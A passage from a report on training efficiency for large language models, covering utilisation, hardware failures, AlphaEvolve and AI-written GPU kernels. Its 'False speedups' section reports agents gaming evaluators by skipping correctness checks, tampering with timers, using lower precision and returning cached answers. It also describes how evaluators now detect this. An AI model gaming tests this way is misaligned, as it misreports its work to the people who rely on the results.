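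The network between servers or racks has changed even less. Llama 3's H100s and Beam's GB300s both had 400 gigabits per second per GPU, although the GB300's peak compute is 2.3 times as high by Reflection's count. The newer machines partly compensate by connecting 72 GPUs, instead of eight, with NVLink, and Reflection kept Beam's tensor and expert parallelism inside that group.

Sparse models make communication harder to hide. For each token it receives, an expert with a hidden layer of width h does 6dh FLOPs in the forward pass, where d is the length of the token's vector. Sending the vector to the expert and the result back takes 4d bytes at 16 bits. Dividing each by the hardware's speed gives the ratio that MegaScale-MoE uses:

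computing time / communication time = 1.5 × h × bandwidth / peak

If the ratio is below 1, the experts finish before their data can arrive, so overlapping computation with communication can't hide all of the communication. ByteDance's model has wide experts (h = 14,336), and its ratio on H800s is 4.3 over NVLink and 1.1 over the network. Many recent models use smaller experts. Qwen3-235B has h = 1,536, which gives a ratio of 0.47 over the H800's NVLink and 0.12 over its 400-gigabit network. On the GB200, its ratio is 0.83 over NVLink but less than 0.05 over a network of the same speed. Computing attention during the transfers can hide some of the remaining communication, but a better kernel can't change the ratio.

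*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) describes how DeepSeek's engineers handled this problem. They avoided tensor parallelism, overlapped communication with both attention and expert computation, and used up to 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for communication. They also restricted each token's eight routed experts to at most four servers, so a token crosses the network up to four times instead of eight, and NVLink distributes it within each server. But this restriction changes which experts a token can use, so an engineer or agent who has to leave the model unchanged could not add it later.

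A low MFU can be worth accepting if the model needs much less arithmetic. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token and Llama 3 uses 405 billion, so V3 needs about an eleventh of the arithmetic per token. But the saving in arithmetic doesn't always make up for a lower MFU. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) compares two mixture-of-experts designs in real pretraining runs. One had the lower loss for a given number of FLOPs, but the other had a 1.2 times higher MFU, and by the later part of the runs it had the lower loss for a given amount of hardware time.

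### How 8-bit training lowers MFU

As with Hu's 4-bit run, an 8-bit run can train faster at a lower MFU, because the chip's peak is higher. The H100's peak is 989 TFLOP/s at 16 bits and 1,979 at 8 bits. Patel and Nishball give results at both precisions for a model of GPT-3's size on 128 H100s:

16-bit: 54% × 989 = 534 TFLOP/s

8-bit: 39.5% × 1,979 = 782 TFLOP/s

The 8-bit run was 46% faster, although its MFU was more than a quarter lower. It also used 2.46 joules per token instead of 3.63. For Llama 3 405B on 2,304 H100s, MFU fell from about 54% to 43%, while speed rose by about 59%.

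Amdahl's law explains why the speed doesn't double. If 8-bit arithmetic halves the time for matrix multiplication and leaves everything else unchanged, a speedup of 1.46 means multiplication took 63% of the 16-bit step. That is within the 60 to 80% that Jaber and Jaber consider typical. Communication takes a larger share of the shorter step, so overlapping it with computation matters more after a switch to 8 bits.

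### The same chips with newer software

The runs in the table differ in model, chip and software, but repeating one benchmark on the same chips isolates the effect of software. Patel and Nishball ran the GPT-3 benchmark with successive versions of NVIDIA's software. Between January and December 2024, the 16-bit MFU rose from 34% to 54%, and throughput rose by 57%. The 8-bit MFU rose from 29.5% to 39.5%, a gain of 34%. They credit better fused matrix-multiplication kernels and communication routines that use fewer processing units, among other changes. An automated system that had reached December's speed in January would have cut the chip time of a 16-bit run that month by over a third.

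MLPerf Training measures the time to train a model to a fixed quality, in rounds about six months apart. Its heavily tuned entries are a more demanding baseline. NVIDIA reported in June 2024 that 512 H100s trained GPT-3 27% faster than a year earlier. This is less than half the gain in Patel and Nishball's 16-bit test, though the periods only partly overlap. Similarly, FlashAttention helped much less against an MLPerf record than against ordinary code.

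Gains on the H100 seem to have shrunk towards the end of its second year in mass use. For Llama 3 8B, Patel and Nishball found only a slight improvement between November 2024 and April 2025. This is weak evidence of a plateau, because the model is smaller and the period was only five months. But engineers had probably fixed the largest inefficiencies by then.

Each new chip starts the process again. On the MLPerf benchmark with Llama 3.1 405B, NVIDIA trained 2.2 times as fast on 512 GB200s as on 512 Hopper chips, the H100's generation. One round later, NVIDIA reported that 512 GB300s were 1.9 times as fast as those GB200s, or 4.2 times as fast as the Hopper chips. The newer chip accounts for only part of the second speedup. According to Wccftech, the GB300 was up to 60% faster than the GB200 in the June 2026 round. If that ratio also applied in the earlier round, software and numerical precision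 would account for the remaining factor of about 1.2.

Those two are hard to separate because NVIDIA attributes part of the recent gains on unchanged Blackwell chips to 4-bit training. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Blackwell GB300 Sets New AI Training Records* reports that GB300 throughput rose from 1,088 TFLOP/s in November 2025 to 1,648 in June 2026, a gain of 51% in about seven months, and the same doubt applies to those figures. The article also repeats a claim that software made the GB200 four times as efficient, which is hard to interpret without knowing the starting version and the precision.

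Software also explains some of the difference between Meta's 41% for Llama 3 and the 54% in NVIDIA's benchmark of the same model. If Meta's run had reached 54%, it would have been about 32% faster. But the benchmark used a seventh as many GPUs, so 32% is an upper estimate of the speedup Meta would have gotten from later software.

### Failures, restarts and slow machines

MFU measures efficiency only while a job is running, and large jobs stop often. All the GPUs work in step, so one failed chip can halt thousands. During 54 days of training Llama 3, Meta recorded 466 interruptions. It had planned 47 of them, mostly for maintenance. The other 419 occurred about once every three hours, and Meta attributed about 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. The largest categories were faulty GPUs (148), GPU memory (72), software bugs (54) and network switches or cables (35). Meta's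 paper gives faulty GPUs as 30.1% of the total, but 148 out of 419 is 35.3%.

Despite this, Meta spent more than 90% of the time on useful training. Its software restarted jobs and diagnosed faults well enough that only three interruptions needed significant manual work. Earlier runs had gone much worse. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) reports that Meta's training of OPT-175B on 992 A100s was interrupted more than 40 times in two weeks. The survey also cites a run that should have taken about 25 days at its measured MFU but took about 57.

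Jobs on more chips fail more often, but the failure rate per chip varies widely. *TrainMover* (2024) cites a mean of 7.9 hours between failures for jobs on 1,024 GPUs at Meta. At the same rate per chip, a job on 16,384 GPUs would fail about every half hour, roughly six times as often as Llama 3's training run did.

| Run | Chips | Period | Goodput |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B | 16,384 H100 | 54 days | over 90% |
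| ByteDance, with ByteRobust | 9,600 GPUs | 3 months | 97% |
| Beam, whole run | 6,144 GB300 | 21.9 days | 77.0% |
| Beam, last fifth of steps | 6,144 GB300 | 3.4 days | 92.3% |

The 97% comes from *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), which also reports about 44,000 failures over the same three months. That would be one every three minutes, so the count probably covers many other jobs. About 6,000 of these failures produced no explicit error. ByteRobust looks for sudden jumps in the loss or gradients to find such faults, but by then the fault has affected training.

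Beam recovered 103 times, about once every 4.7 hours. The median recovery took 9.7 minutes to reach the next training step. At that rate, all 103 would account for 0.7 days of the five lost. Reflection used the cluster for other purposes for another 1.7 days. Most of the rest probably went to repeated steps and a few long outages, since several power failures took down the whole fleet.

After a restart, the job also took a median of 34 minutes to return to 90% of its normal speed, and in 19 cases it crashed again before fully recovering. The slow recovery lowers Beam's average MFU rather than its goodput.

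Reflection's engineers concluded that the number of failures depended more on the cluster than on their software, so they worked on reducing the time lost to each one. For the last fifth of the run, they adjusted alert thresholds and the frequency of checkpoints (saved copies of the model's state) and improved the detection of faulty hardware. An agent could plausibly propose routine changes like these, though testing them takes days on thousands of GPUs. Because the final period was short, luck may also have contributed to its results.

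Slow machines, or stragglers, cause a less visible loss because every other GPU waits for them while the job appears to run normally. *TrainMover* cites an average slowdown of 35% from network faults and competing background tasks. Meta built tools to pick out the most suspicious communications, and could usually find the slow machine by checking a few of them. Midday heat also lowered the clock speeds of the GPUs training Llama 3, and throughput varied by 1 to 2% over the day.

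Beam's average MFU of 18% multiplied by its goodput of 77% means that the run used about 14% of its chips' peak over the 21.9 days. An estimate from its 23.8 trillion tokens and 23.4 billion active parameters gives about 13%. Excluding the 1.7 days of other use, goodput was about 83%. If goodput had been 92% throughout, Reflection would have saved roughly as much time as it did by replacing the normalisation kernel.

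## AlphaEvolve in Google's training stack

The engineers who tuned Llama 3 and Beam did most of the work by hand. Google has automated a small part of this work for Gemini, its main family of language models, using a system called AlphaEvolve. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, report that the system sped up one of Gemini's matrix-multiplication kernels by 23% and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. They also report gains in attention and in job scheduling, but the evidence differs from case to case:

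| Target | Baseline | Gain | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix-multiplication kernel | experts' rule for choosing tiles | 23% faster | tests on TPUs |
| Gemini training | same | 1% less time | new rule in production, method of measurement not given |
| Attention kernel for inference | compiler's output | 32% faster | tests on one configuration |
| Job scheduling | rule already in production | 0.7% of computing capacity | measurements across the fleet |

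### How the search works

The user supplies a working program, marks the blocks of code that AlphaEvolve may change, and writes an evaluator, a function that runs a program and returns one or more scores. AlphaEvolve then repeats a loop:

1. It picks a parent from a database of earlier programs, plus a few others as inspiration.
2. It builds a prompt from these programs, their scores and any background the user has supplied.
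3. A language model proposes edits, each consisting of a passage to find in the parent and the text to replace it.
4. The evaluator runs and scores the edited program.
5. If the program is promising, it goes into the database and can become a parent.

AlphaEvolve uses two ideas from older evolutionary algorithms to keep its database from filling with near copies of the best program, which would soon happen if that program were always the parent. The first, MAP-Elites, keeps the best program of each kind. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) gives length and complexity as examples of what distinguishes the kinds. The second keeps several separate populations, or islands, that only occasionally exchange programs. A slow program with an unusual design can therefore survive long enough to become the ancestor of a fast one.

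The 2025 results came from two models, Gemini 2.0 Flash for a large number of quick proposals and Gemini 2.0 Pro for fewer, better ones. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of proposals, whereas FunSearch, Google DeepMind's earlier system, needed millions and had to test each one within 20 minutes on a single processor. AlphaEvolve can use about 100 compute-hours per candidate, so it can time code on real accelerators. It saves some of that time by running small tests on candidates first.

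Novikov and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve on two mathematical problems with parts of the system switched off. Results got worse when every proposal started from the original program instead of an evolved one. Using only a small model also made results worse on the one problem where they tried it. They did not repeat these tests on kernels.

The language model does not select which program it edits next or which tests to run. Chen and colleagues criticised this restriction and removed it in AVO.

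### The tiling rule for Gemini

Google's engineers write some of Gemini's kernels in Pallas, an extension of the JAX framework. One of these kernels multiplies matrices tile by tile, and its speed depends on the tiles' three dimensions. The best dimensions vary with the shapes of the matrices, the chip's memory and multiplication unit, and the operations fused into the kernel or run around it. Experts had written a heuristic, code that takes the matrix shapes and returns the tile dimensions. AlphaEvolve evolved this heuristic and did not change the multiplication, so no candidate heuristic could produce a wrong answer, apart from differences in rounding.

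Novikov and colleagues collected the shapes automatically from the kernel's users. The search used half of the shapes as targets and scored each candidate by its running time on real TPUs. They used the other half to test whether the finished heuristic worked on new shapes, because a heuristic could otherwise score well by memorising good tiles for the shapes it had seen. The 23% is an average "across all kernels", which may include shapes from the search.

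The search took days. Novikov and colleagues say the same work used to take experts several months, while Google DeepMind's post announcing the system, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), says it took weeks. Google now uses the new heuristic in production. The 1% saving in training time is harder to interpret because Novikov and colleagues don't explain whether they measured it on whole training runs or calculated it from the kernel's share of training time.

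They don't publish that share either, but one can estimate it by running Amdahl's law backwards. If a kernel takes a fraction f of the training time and becomes s times faster, then:

fraction of training time saved = f × (1 − 1/s)

f = fraction of training time saved / (1 − 1/s)

"23% faster" could mean a speedup of 1.23 or 23% less running time, which give slightly different answers:

speedup of 1.23: f = 0.01 / (1 − 1/1.23) = 5.3%

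23% less time: f = 0.01 / 0.23 = 4.3%

Rounding adds more uncertainty than the wording does. If the true saving was between 0.5% and 1.5%, the kernel's share was about 2% to 8%. The estimate also assumes that the shapes Gemini uses most gained about as much as the average shape.

According to Jaber and Jaber, matrix multiplication typically takes 60 to 80% of running time on GPUs. If that share held for Gemini, and all of its matrix multiplication, not just this kernel, had become 1.23 times faster, training time would have fallen by 11 to 15%. The same kernel speedup can therefore save 1% of training time or more than ten times as much, depending on how much of the training step the kernel takes up. A 1% saving would raise the MFU of a run like PaLM's from 46% to about 46.5%.

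Ten successive savings of 1% would cut training time by almost 10%. If each took days instead of months to find, engineers could try to optimize many kernels that now aren't worth their time. The total would still depend on finding enough kernels that take up a similar share of training time and have similar room for improvement.

### Whether the baseline was good enough

One objection to the 23% is that the experts' heuristic was not the best available baseline. An autotuner that times many tile sizes for each shape should do at least as well on those shapes as a general rule, if it searches widely enough. CATWILD, Google's compiler tuner, gained 10 to 25% on individual operations this way, so ordinary tile tuning might have produced much of the gain.

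Novikov and colleagues answer that an autotuner has to run again whenever a shape changes, which interrupts research, while a good heuristic works immediately on any shape. This argument is strong for research, where shapes change often, but weaker for a large final run, which repeats the same shapes for weeks, so tuning them would soon save more time than it took. Since they report no comparison with an autotuner, it is unclear how much of the 23% required a language model. The objection matters less for the 1%, because Google did save that time relative to its previous heuristic.

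The same doubt applies to a result in chip design. AlphaEvolve removed some unnecessary bits from a circuit in a future TPU, but Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that tools used later in Google's design process also found the same bits independently.

In *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* (2025), Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, calls the infrastructure gains impressive but says there is too little information to evaluate them in depth. He asks how much human time, how many attempts and how much computing the results required, including for the attempts that failed. Without those figures, nobody outside Google can tell whether the kernel was a typical case or the best of many.

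AlphaEvolve's best-known discovery about matrix multiplication is a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications instead of 49. It played no part in speeding up Gemini. Novikov and colleagues note that methods with fewer than 49 multiplications already existed, but say these don't count as baselines because they can't be applied recursively to larger matrices. Davis doubts the discovery has much practical value. When the matrices contain only real numbers, as they do in language models, the method still does some complex multiplications, each of which takes three real ones. He puts the total at between 50 and 144 real multiplications.

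### Attention and scheduling

The attention result concerns inference (running a finished model), not training. Google's version of FlashAttention is a Pallas kernel that the XLA compiler translates into increasingly detailed intermediate code. AlphaEvolve edited that code directly, for one configuration of a heavily used model that runs on GPUs. It made the kernel 32% faster, or "up to 32.5%" in Google DeepMind's announcement, and the code that prepares the kernel's inputs and processes its outputs 15% faster. AlphaEvolve checked each candidate on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for every possible input. Novikov and colleagues don't report that Google deployed it.

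AlphaEvolve's 32% speedup was measured against the compiler's unmodified output, which is probably much easier to beat than the hand-written kernels that AVO's agent competed with. Zadouri and colleagues' hand-written kernel, for example, beat a Triton version by a wide margin. The 32% is therefore compatible with AVO's gains of a few percent. It provides no evidence about the backward pass, because it was measured on inference, which doesn't use one.

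Google has better production evidence for the scheduling result. Its cluster manager, Borg, places jobs on machines with limited processor capacity and memory. If a machine runs out of one while it still has plenty of the other, the remainder is stranded. AlphaEvolve evolved the rule that ranks the machines that could take a job:

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Here c is the fraction of the machine's free processor capacity that the job would take, and m is the fraction of its free memory. Suppose a job needs 2 processor cores and 8 gigabytes. On a machine with 10 cores and 40 gigabytes free, c and m are both 0.2, so the score is −2.4. On a machine with 4 cores and 80 gigabytes free, c is 0.5 and m is 0.1, so the score is −5.8. The first machine ranks higher because on the second the job would use half of the free cores, leaving only two for the remaining 72 gigabytes of memory.

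The search used a simulator built from past workloads, and Google tested the rule on recent workloads that the search had not seen. After deploying the rule across its fleet, Google measured that it recovered an average of 0.7% of the fleet's computing resources. By May 2025 the rule had been in production for more than a year. It saves capacity by packing different jobs onto shared machines, but a large training run usually has its machines to itself, so the 0.7% shouldn't be added to the 1% when estimating how much faster training could become.

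### Compilers and later work at Google

AlphaEvolve has done less well against some mature compiler heuristics. Google slides hosted by LLVM (2025) describe using it to evolve LLVM's inlining rule, scored by the speed of the Clang compiler. The first version caused a 33% slowdown and the last a 0.2% slowdown, about level with the manual heuristics. For register allocation, which decides which values stay in the processor's registers, the slowdown on Google Search fell from 0.55% to 0.15%. The evolved allocation rule was much simpler than the manual one, which may make it easier to maintain, but neither evolved rule produced faster programs than its manual counterpart.

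The slides also give preliminary results for XLA, which are more relevant to training. AlphaEvolve did 7% better than manual heuristics at choosing among equivalent ways to rewrite a program, though the score came from a cost model, not measured speed. Its solution for splitting models across chips would have placed fourth among 20 teams in an earlier Google contest, behind three human teams. That task is close to the choice of parallel layout that engineers make for large runs.

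Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (May 2026), a post on the system's impact, describes it as a regular tool in TPU design. The post reports that AlphaEvolve found better rules for managing a cache in two days, work that had previously taken people months. AlphaEvolve also cut by 20% the extra data that Google's Spanner database writes, and provided insights for compiler changes that reduced the storage footprint of software by nearly 9%. The post gives no new figure for Gemini's training time. Google may have kept later gains private, or may have found few worth announcing.

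### Customer results

Google made AlphaEvolve generally available to cloud customers in July 2026. The largest training gains come from these customers, but only Google and the customers have reported them. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) quotes the payments company Klarna as saying it doubled the throughput of one of its largest training pipelines. The search tried nearly 6,000 programs over three weeks.

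Klarna also says that the model's quality improved and that the search found "deep architectural rewrites", so some of the gain may come from changing the model rather than running the same one faster. InfoQ (2026) reports that training remained bit-for-bit reproducible. That normally means that two runs of the new code give identical results, which could still differ from those of the old code.

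It is also unclear how well optimised Klarna's pipeline was at the start. *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an anonymous blog post, describes it as already well optimised, but the early improvements it reports include mixed-precision training and asynchronous data transfers, both standard in large training runs. Later versions accumulated metrics on the GPU and copied them to the host only at the end, much as Tao and colleagues removed waits from their own code. If this second-hand account is right, much of the doubling came from adopting common practice.

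The weak baseline is easier to see at Schrödinger, which makes chemistry software. Sanu and Nawalgaria (2026), in *How Schrödinger sped up molecular discovery by 4x with Alphaevolve*, report a fourfold speedup in both training and inference for models that predict the forces between atoms. The bottleneck was a calculation of long-range interactions, which the original code often did with simple loops. AlphaEvolve replaced the loops with batched matrix multiplications that run in parallel. At first, only 40 of 5,000 evaluations produced a program that was both correct and faster than the original, but the success rate later rose above 60%. Schrödinger next plans to try AlphaEvolve on custom GPU kernels, to see whether it can improve on code that human engineers have tuned.

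## Machine-written GPU kernels measured against hardware limits

Speedups are easier to compare in benchmarks than in customers' reports because every system starts from the same code. In the early benchmarks, though, that code was easy to beat. In KernelBench (2025), the best known, a language model is given a PyTorch program and has to write a faster GPU kernel. The main score is the share of kernels that are correct and beat PyTorch by more than a chosen factor. PyTorch runs in eager mode for this comparison, so it launches a separate kernel for each operation and no compiler fuses them.

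### How far PyTorch is from the bound

SOLAR, NVIDIA's tool for calculating speed-of-light bounds, shows how weak that baseline is. Huang and colleagues compared PyTorch's speed on an H100 with the fused bound, which assumes that intermediate results never leave the chip. The table gives the average headroom (geometric means) with and without PyTorch's compiler:

| KernelBench level | Problems | Headroom, eager | Headroom, compiled |
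|---|---|---|---|
| 1: single operations | 100 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| 2: short sequences of operations | 100 | 21.6 | 14.3 |
| 3: older architectures, such as ResNet | 50 | 54.6 | 47.7 |
| 4: full models | 20 | 10.2 | 4.8 |

On a typical Level 3 problem, a kernel could be ten times as fast as PyTorch and still take more than five times as long as the hardware bound.

These factors don't apply to a production stack. Llama 3's training run had an MFU of 41%, so perfect software could have made it at most 1/0.41 = 2.4 times as fast at the same precision. A headroom factor of 54.6 is possible only because eager PyTorch leaves most of the chip idle on these problems, whereas large training runs already use fused kernels, FlashAttention and the vendor's libraries.

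The fused bound is also optimistic because it assumes unlimited on-chip memory, so each number has to be loaded from main memory only once. A stricter version that uses the actual on-chip memory size lowers the eager headroom from 4.3 to 1.9 on Level 1 and from 21.6 to 10.5 on Level 2. Neither version accounts for the power limits that slow real chips.

### SOL-ExecBench

In March 2026 NVIDIA released *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that scores kernels against the hardware limit. A language model extracted 7,400 pieces of computation from 124 recent models, and the researchers selected 235 of these as problems for the B200, most with 16 different input sizes.

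SOLAR derives the bound for each problem. A language model translates the PyTorch code into a simple mathematical form, and SOLAR runs both versions to check that their outputs match. Ordinary code then counts the FLOPs and bytes and applies the roofline formula. When Huang and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for the bound directly, it was right on 96% of KernelBench's single operations but only 38% of the more complicated Level 3 problems.

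The benchmark turns a kernel's running time T into a score between 0 and 1:

SOL score = (B − L) / ((T − L) + (B − L))

Here B is the baseline's time and L is the speed-of-light bound. If the baseline takes 100 microseconds and the bound is 50, a kernel that takes 100 microseconds scores 50/(50 + 50) = 0.5, one that takes 75 scores 50/(25 + 50) = 0.67, and one that reaches the bound scores 1. The same saving raises the score more near the bound. Cutting the time from 100 to 90 microseconds adds 0.06, while cutting it from 60 to 50 adds 0.17.

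NVIDIA's own agents, which could use only PyTorch and standard Python packages, reached a median score of 0.732, on a scale where the original PyTorch code scores 0.5. That score means the median solution closed about 63% of the gap to the bound, and would take 68 microseconds in the example. The score measures progress over the original code better than it measures remaining headroom. If the original code had taken 1,000 microseconds instead of 100, a solution with the same score would take about 400, still eight times the bound.

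Only 46 of the 235 problems are backward passes, although the backward pass accounts for about two thirds of the arithmetic in training. None of the 46 uses 8-bit or 4-bit arithmetic. Every problem runs on a single GPU, so the benchmark leaves out communication between GPUs. It also weights all problems equally, and only 10 are plain matrix multiplications, while 81 are attention problems.

### Cursor's three-week run

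Cursor, which makes a programming tool, ran a larger group of agents on the same problems. In *Speeding up GPU kernels by 38% with a multi-agent system*, Wilson Lin, Modi and colleagues describe a planning agent that divided the work among the others for three weeks, using 27 B200s. The agents wrote kernels in low-level GPU code. The geometric mean speedup was 1.38 times over PyTorch code that a single agent had already optimised. The group beat this baseline on 149 problems, 45 of them by more than a factor of two, and failed to beat it on the other 86.

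Their median SOL score was 0.56, which is not comparable with NVIDIA's 0.732 because a score of 0.5 now represents the single agent's code. The median solution closed about a fifth of the remaining gap between that code and the hardware limit.

The comparisons with human experts are more informative. A matrix multiplication kernel that the agents wrote from scratch reached 86% of the speed of NVIDIA's cuBLAS library, although it was up to 9% faster on some small matrices. Their attention kernel for inference was 1.84 times as fast as the version in FlashInfer, an open-source kernel library.

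Cursor then put the attention kernel into SGLang, a program for running language models, and the first word of each answer arrived 3% sooner. Amdahl's law predicts a speedup of at most 2.3%, because attention takes only 2 to 5% of the time before the first word and the kernel made it 1.84 times as fast. The difference may be noise, or the test may have used inputs that the kernel speeds up more than average.

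### False speedups

An agent scored by a test program can raise its score by exploiting mistakes in that program. The best-known case is Sakana AI's AI CUDA Engineer. In February 2025, Sakana announced that the system had made common PyTorch operations 10 to 100 times as fast. Outside programmers soon found that some of the kernels were wrong or slow. Sakana withdrew the claims and acknowledged that its system had exploited a flaw in the evaluation code that let kernels avoid the correctness check.

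Agents cheat often enough to distort the results of any benchmark that lacks checks for it. NVIDIA rejected 589 of its agents' submissions to SOL-ExecBench, or 14.5%. The most common offence, in 259 submissions, was computing at lower precision than the problem required. Others tampered with the timer, did work where the timer couldn't detect it, or returned answers saved from an earlier run.

A poor correctness check can let a wrong kernel score a large speedup. Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026), in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, found that a kernel could pass 4 of KernelBench's first 60 problems by returning only zeros. One of these problems is a softmax over rows of 393,216 numbers. Its correct outputs average about 0.0000025, but at 16-bit precision the check accepted errors of up to 0.01. One kernel scored a 283-fold speedup on this problem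 while writing only 0.3% of its output. Another normalised blocks of 1,024 numbers instead of whole rows, and the team believed for two days that it was their best result.

Evaluators have responded by testing each kernel on several sets of random inputs, judging errors relative to the size of the correct answer, and preventing submissions from accessing the timing code. NVIDIA also has a language model inspect every submission, and people review any kernel that might become a new baseline. *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) points out that many benchmarks still test each kernel at only one input size.

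The speed-of-light bound also helps to detect cheating, because a kernel that appears to beat it is probably not legitimate, but there are exceptions. *D2K-BENCH* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Muon, an optimiser that repeatedly multiplies a large rectangular matrix by a smaller square one. A kernel can combine several of the square matrices first and apply them together. For the usual five updates, this reduces the number of multiplications involving the large matrix from ten to four. Some agents' kernels therefore beat the bound, which SOLAR's method had derived from the longer calculation. The two calculations are mathematically equivalent, so by this report's standard the speedup is a real efficiency gain, provided the rounding does no harm.

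### From benchmark to production

*FastKernels* (2026) reports that kernels that do well in isolated tests routinely perform worse inside real inference software, because they have to work with other code, a compiler and less predictable inputs. More fundamentally, most benchmarks don't represent what production chips spend their time on. Yang, Wang and colleagues addressed this in *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (2026) by using 30 operations recorded on Alibaba's inference clusters, weighted by their share of chip time.

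The best of six agents, running GPT-5.5, reached 10.7% of the hardware bound on this weighted measure. On the typical operation, its kernels were 0.85 times as fast as the ones Alibaba already used. Claude Opus 4.7 came closest to those production kernels, at 0.99 times their speed, and the other four agents reached 0.33 or less. The test was unusually hard because the agents had to write in FlyDSL, a language almost absent from their training data. Some avoided this difficulty by calling existing library code. Qwen3.7-Max's code, for example, was correct in 85% of cases, but FlyDSL kernels accounted for only 44% of its running time.

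The production kernels weren't close to the bound either. On the typical operation, GPT-5.5's kernels reached 13% of the bound and Opus 4.7's reached 10%. Dividing each figure by that model's speed relative to the production kernels suggests that the production kernels reached only about 10 to 15%. This is a rough estimate from medians, but it implies that experts also find much of the gap hard to close.

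The agents were much weaker on compute-bound operations, which include large matrix multiplications and dominate training. Opus 4.7's median was 0.9% of the hardware limit on these operations, compared with 21% on memory-bound ones.

Agents have done better in direct competition. In a contest at MLSys 2026, a machine-learning systems conference, teams submitted B200 kernels for inference tasks from *FlashInfer-Bench* (2026). They could let agents work alone or give them directions. In *SyFI Team Wins CUDA Kernel Agent Contest at MLSys 2026*, Kamahori, Gao and colleagues (2026) report that the contest received 245 submissions and that no human wrote any of their team's kernel code. Their fully autonomous entry won its category for GatedDeltaNet kernels, and their human-directed entry came second in the corresponding assisted category.

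For another entry, described in *Agentic Kernel Optimization*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) had agents write a kernel for DeepSeek-V3's mixture-of-experts layer. The speedup depended heavily on the baseline. On the team's own machine, the kernel was 92.7 times as fast as the PyTorch version but only 1.97 times as fast as FlashInfer's existing kernel. In the official evaluation, it was 1.71 times as fast as FlashInfer's. The largest speedups over PyTorch, 103 to 240 times, came on inputs of 16 tokens or fewer, where kernel launch time matters most. On inputs of 901 to 14,107 tokens, which are closer to those used in training, the speedups were 38 to 74 times. For the longest input, the two matrix multiplications already kept the chip's processing units at least 95% busy.

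### Gains for a whole workload

The largest gains on whole workloads come from AMD. Its *GEAK v4* (2026) describes agents that profile a running model, estimate how much each kernel could contribute to overall speed, and keep a new kernel only if the whole system becomes faster. On five models, the agents raised inference throughput by 25 to 108%.

Such gains are possible only where one slow kernel takes up much of the running time. The agents raised Qwen3-14B's throughput by 96% by replacing a Triton matrix multiplication with one written in FlyDSL. By Amdahl's law, the old kernel must have taken at least 1 − 1/1.96 = 49% of the running time. In another model, the agents gained 60% by switching the same kernel to AMD's own kernel library, which is more like choosing a better default than inventing a new kernel. A training team would probably have noticed such a slow matrix multiplication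 before starting a large run. On a set of important, already tuned kernels, GEAK's average gain was 33%, compared with 9% for Anthropic's Claude Code without AMD's additions.

To estimate how much machine-written kernels could speed up training, Agarwal and colleagues measured the time spent in each kernel while training a 14-billion-parameter language model on A100s. About 64% went to matrix multiplication and attention, where expert kernels already exist, and 18% to the optimiser, which was running at the limit of memory bandwidth. Another 16% went to operations such as normalisation, where a generated kernel could plausibly be faster than the existing one.

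GPT-5.6 produced verified speedups on 22 of 56 test problems, with a median of 1.235. If the same success rate applied to that 16% of the time, the saving would be:

16.1% × 22/56 × (1 − 1/1.235) = 1.2%

Agarwal and colleagues report roughly 1% in their abstract but 2.4% in their table. The 2.4% figure appears to use the higher success rate and speedup they measured on recommendation models.

This estimate comes from one model at one batch size on an older chip, and memory-bound operations probably take a larger share of the time on newer chips, whose arithmetic has sped up more than their memory. It also assumes that agents can't improve attention at all, but NVIDIA's AVO has done so. Still, even if the kernels in the 16% took no time, training would be only 1.19 times as fast.

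### Whether expert hints still help

Luo and colleagues' agents wrote all the code, but people had to redirect them when they got stuck. The agents kept making small changes after progress had stopped, and sometimes discarded a good idea because an unrelated bug had made it fail.

Oliaro, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Don't Equip*, found that short questions from a person could be enough to help an agent match FlashAttention-3. Their first agent, which worked autonomously with documentation, profiling tools and a memory of earlier lessons, stalled at half of FlashAttention-3's speed. A simpler agent reached 1.13 times FlashAttention-3's speed on the same 26 test cases when a person asked it questions, such as whether a measured gain was only noise. The large gains followed questions that made the agent look at a different part of the system or doubt a limit it had claimed. This is one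 comparison between two systems from the same team, and because the second system added the questions and simplified the design, the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

Li and colleagues ran a broader test, in which five models wrote Triton kernels for 26 tasks with and without written hints from experts. The hints explained the algorithm, data movement and hardware use, but didn't include code or settings. The table gives speed relative to a baseline, the first correct kernels from another model, Claude Fable 5. A failed task counts as half the baseline speed.

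| Model | Without hints | With hints | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.68 | 3.33 | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.38 | 2.31 | 67% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.31 | 2.01 | 53% |
| Kimi K3 | 1.16 | 1.38 | 19% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1.18 | 1.34 | 14% |
| Experts' own kernels | 2.33 | – | – |

Astra's kernels were 15% faster than the experts' even without hints. Part of that lead may come from narrower tuning, because the agents could measure their kernels on the exact test inputs, while the experts had written theirs for general use. Opus 4.8 needed hints to match the experts, and the two weakest models often couldn't turn the hints into fast code. Hints sped up Astra's kernels by another 24%, so the experts still knew things that the strongest model had not found.

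## Speeding up small training scripts

An agent can change more in a complete training script than in a single kernel, because it can also rewrite the data loading, the optimiser and the training loop. Several groups have tested agents on scripts that train small language models. Their results range from a 52-fold speedup to a 2% saving, mostly because people had already tuned some of the starting scripts much more than others.

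### Anthropic's speed-up test

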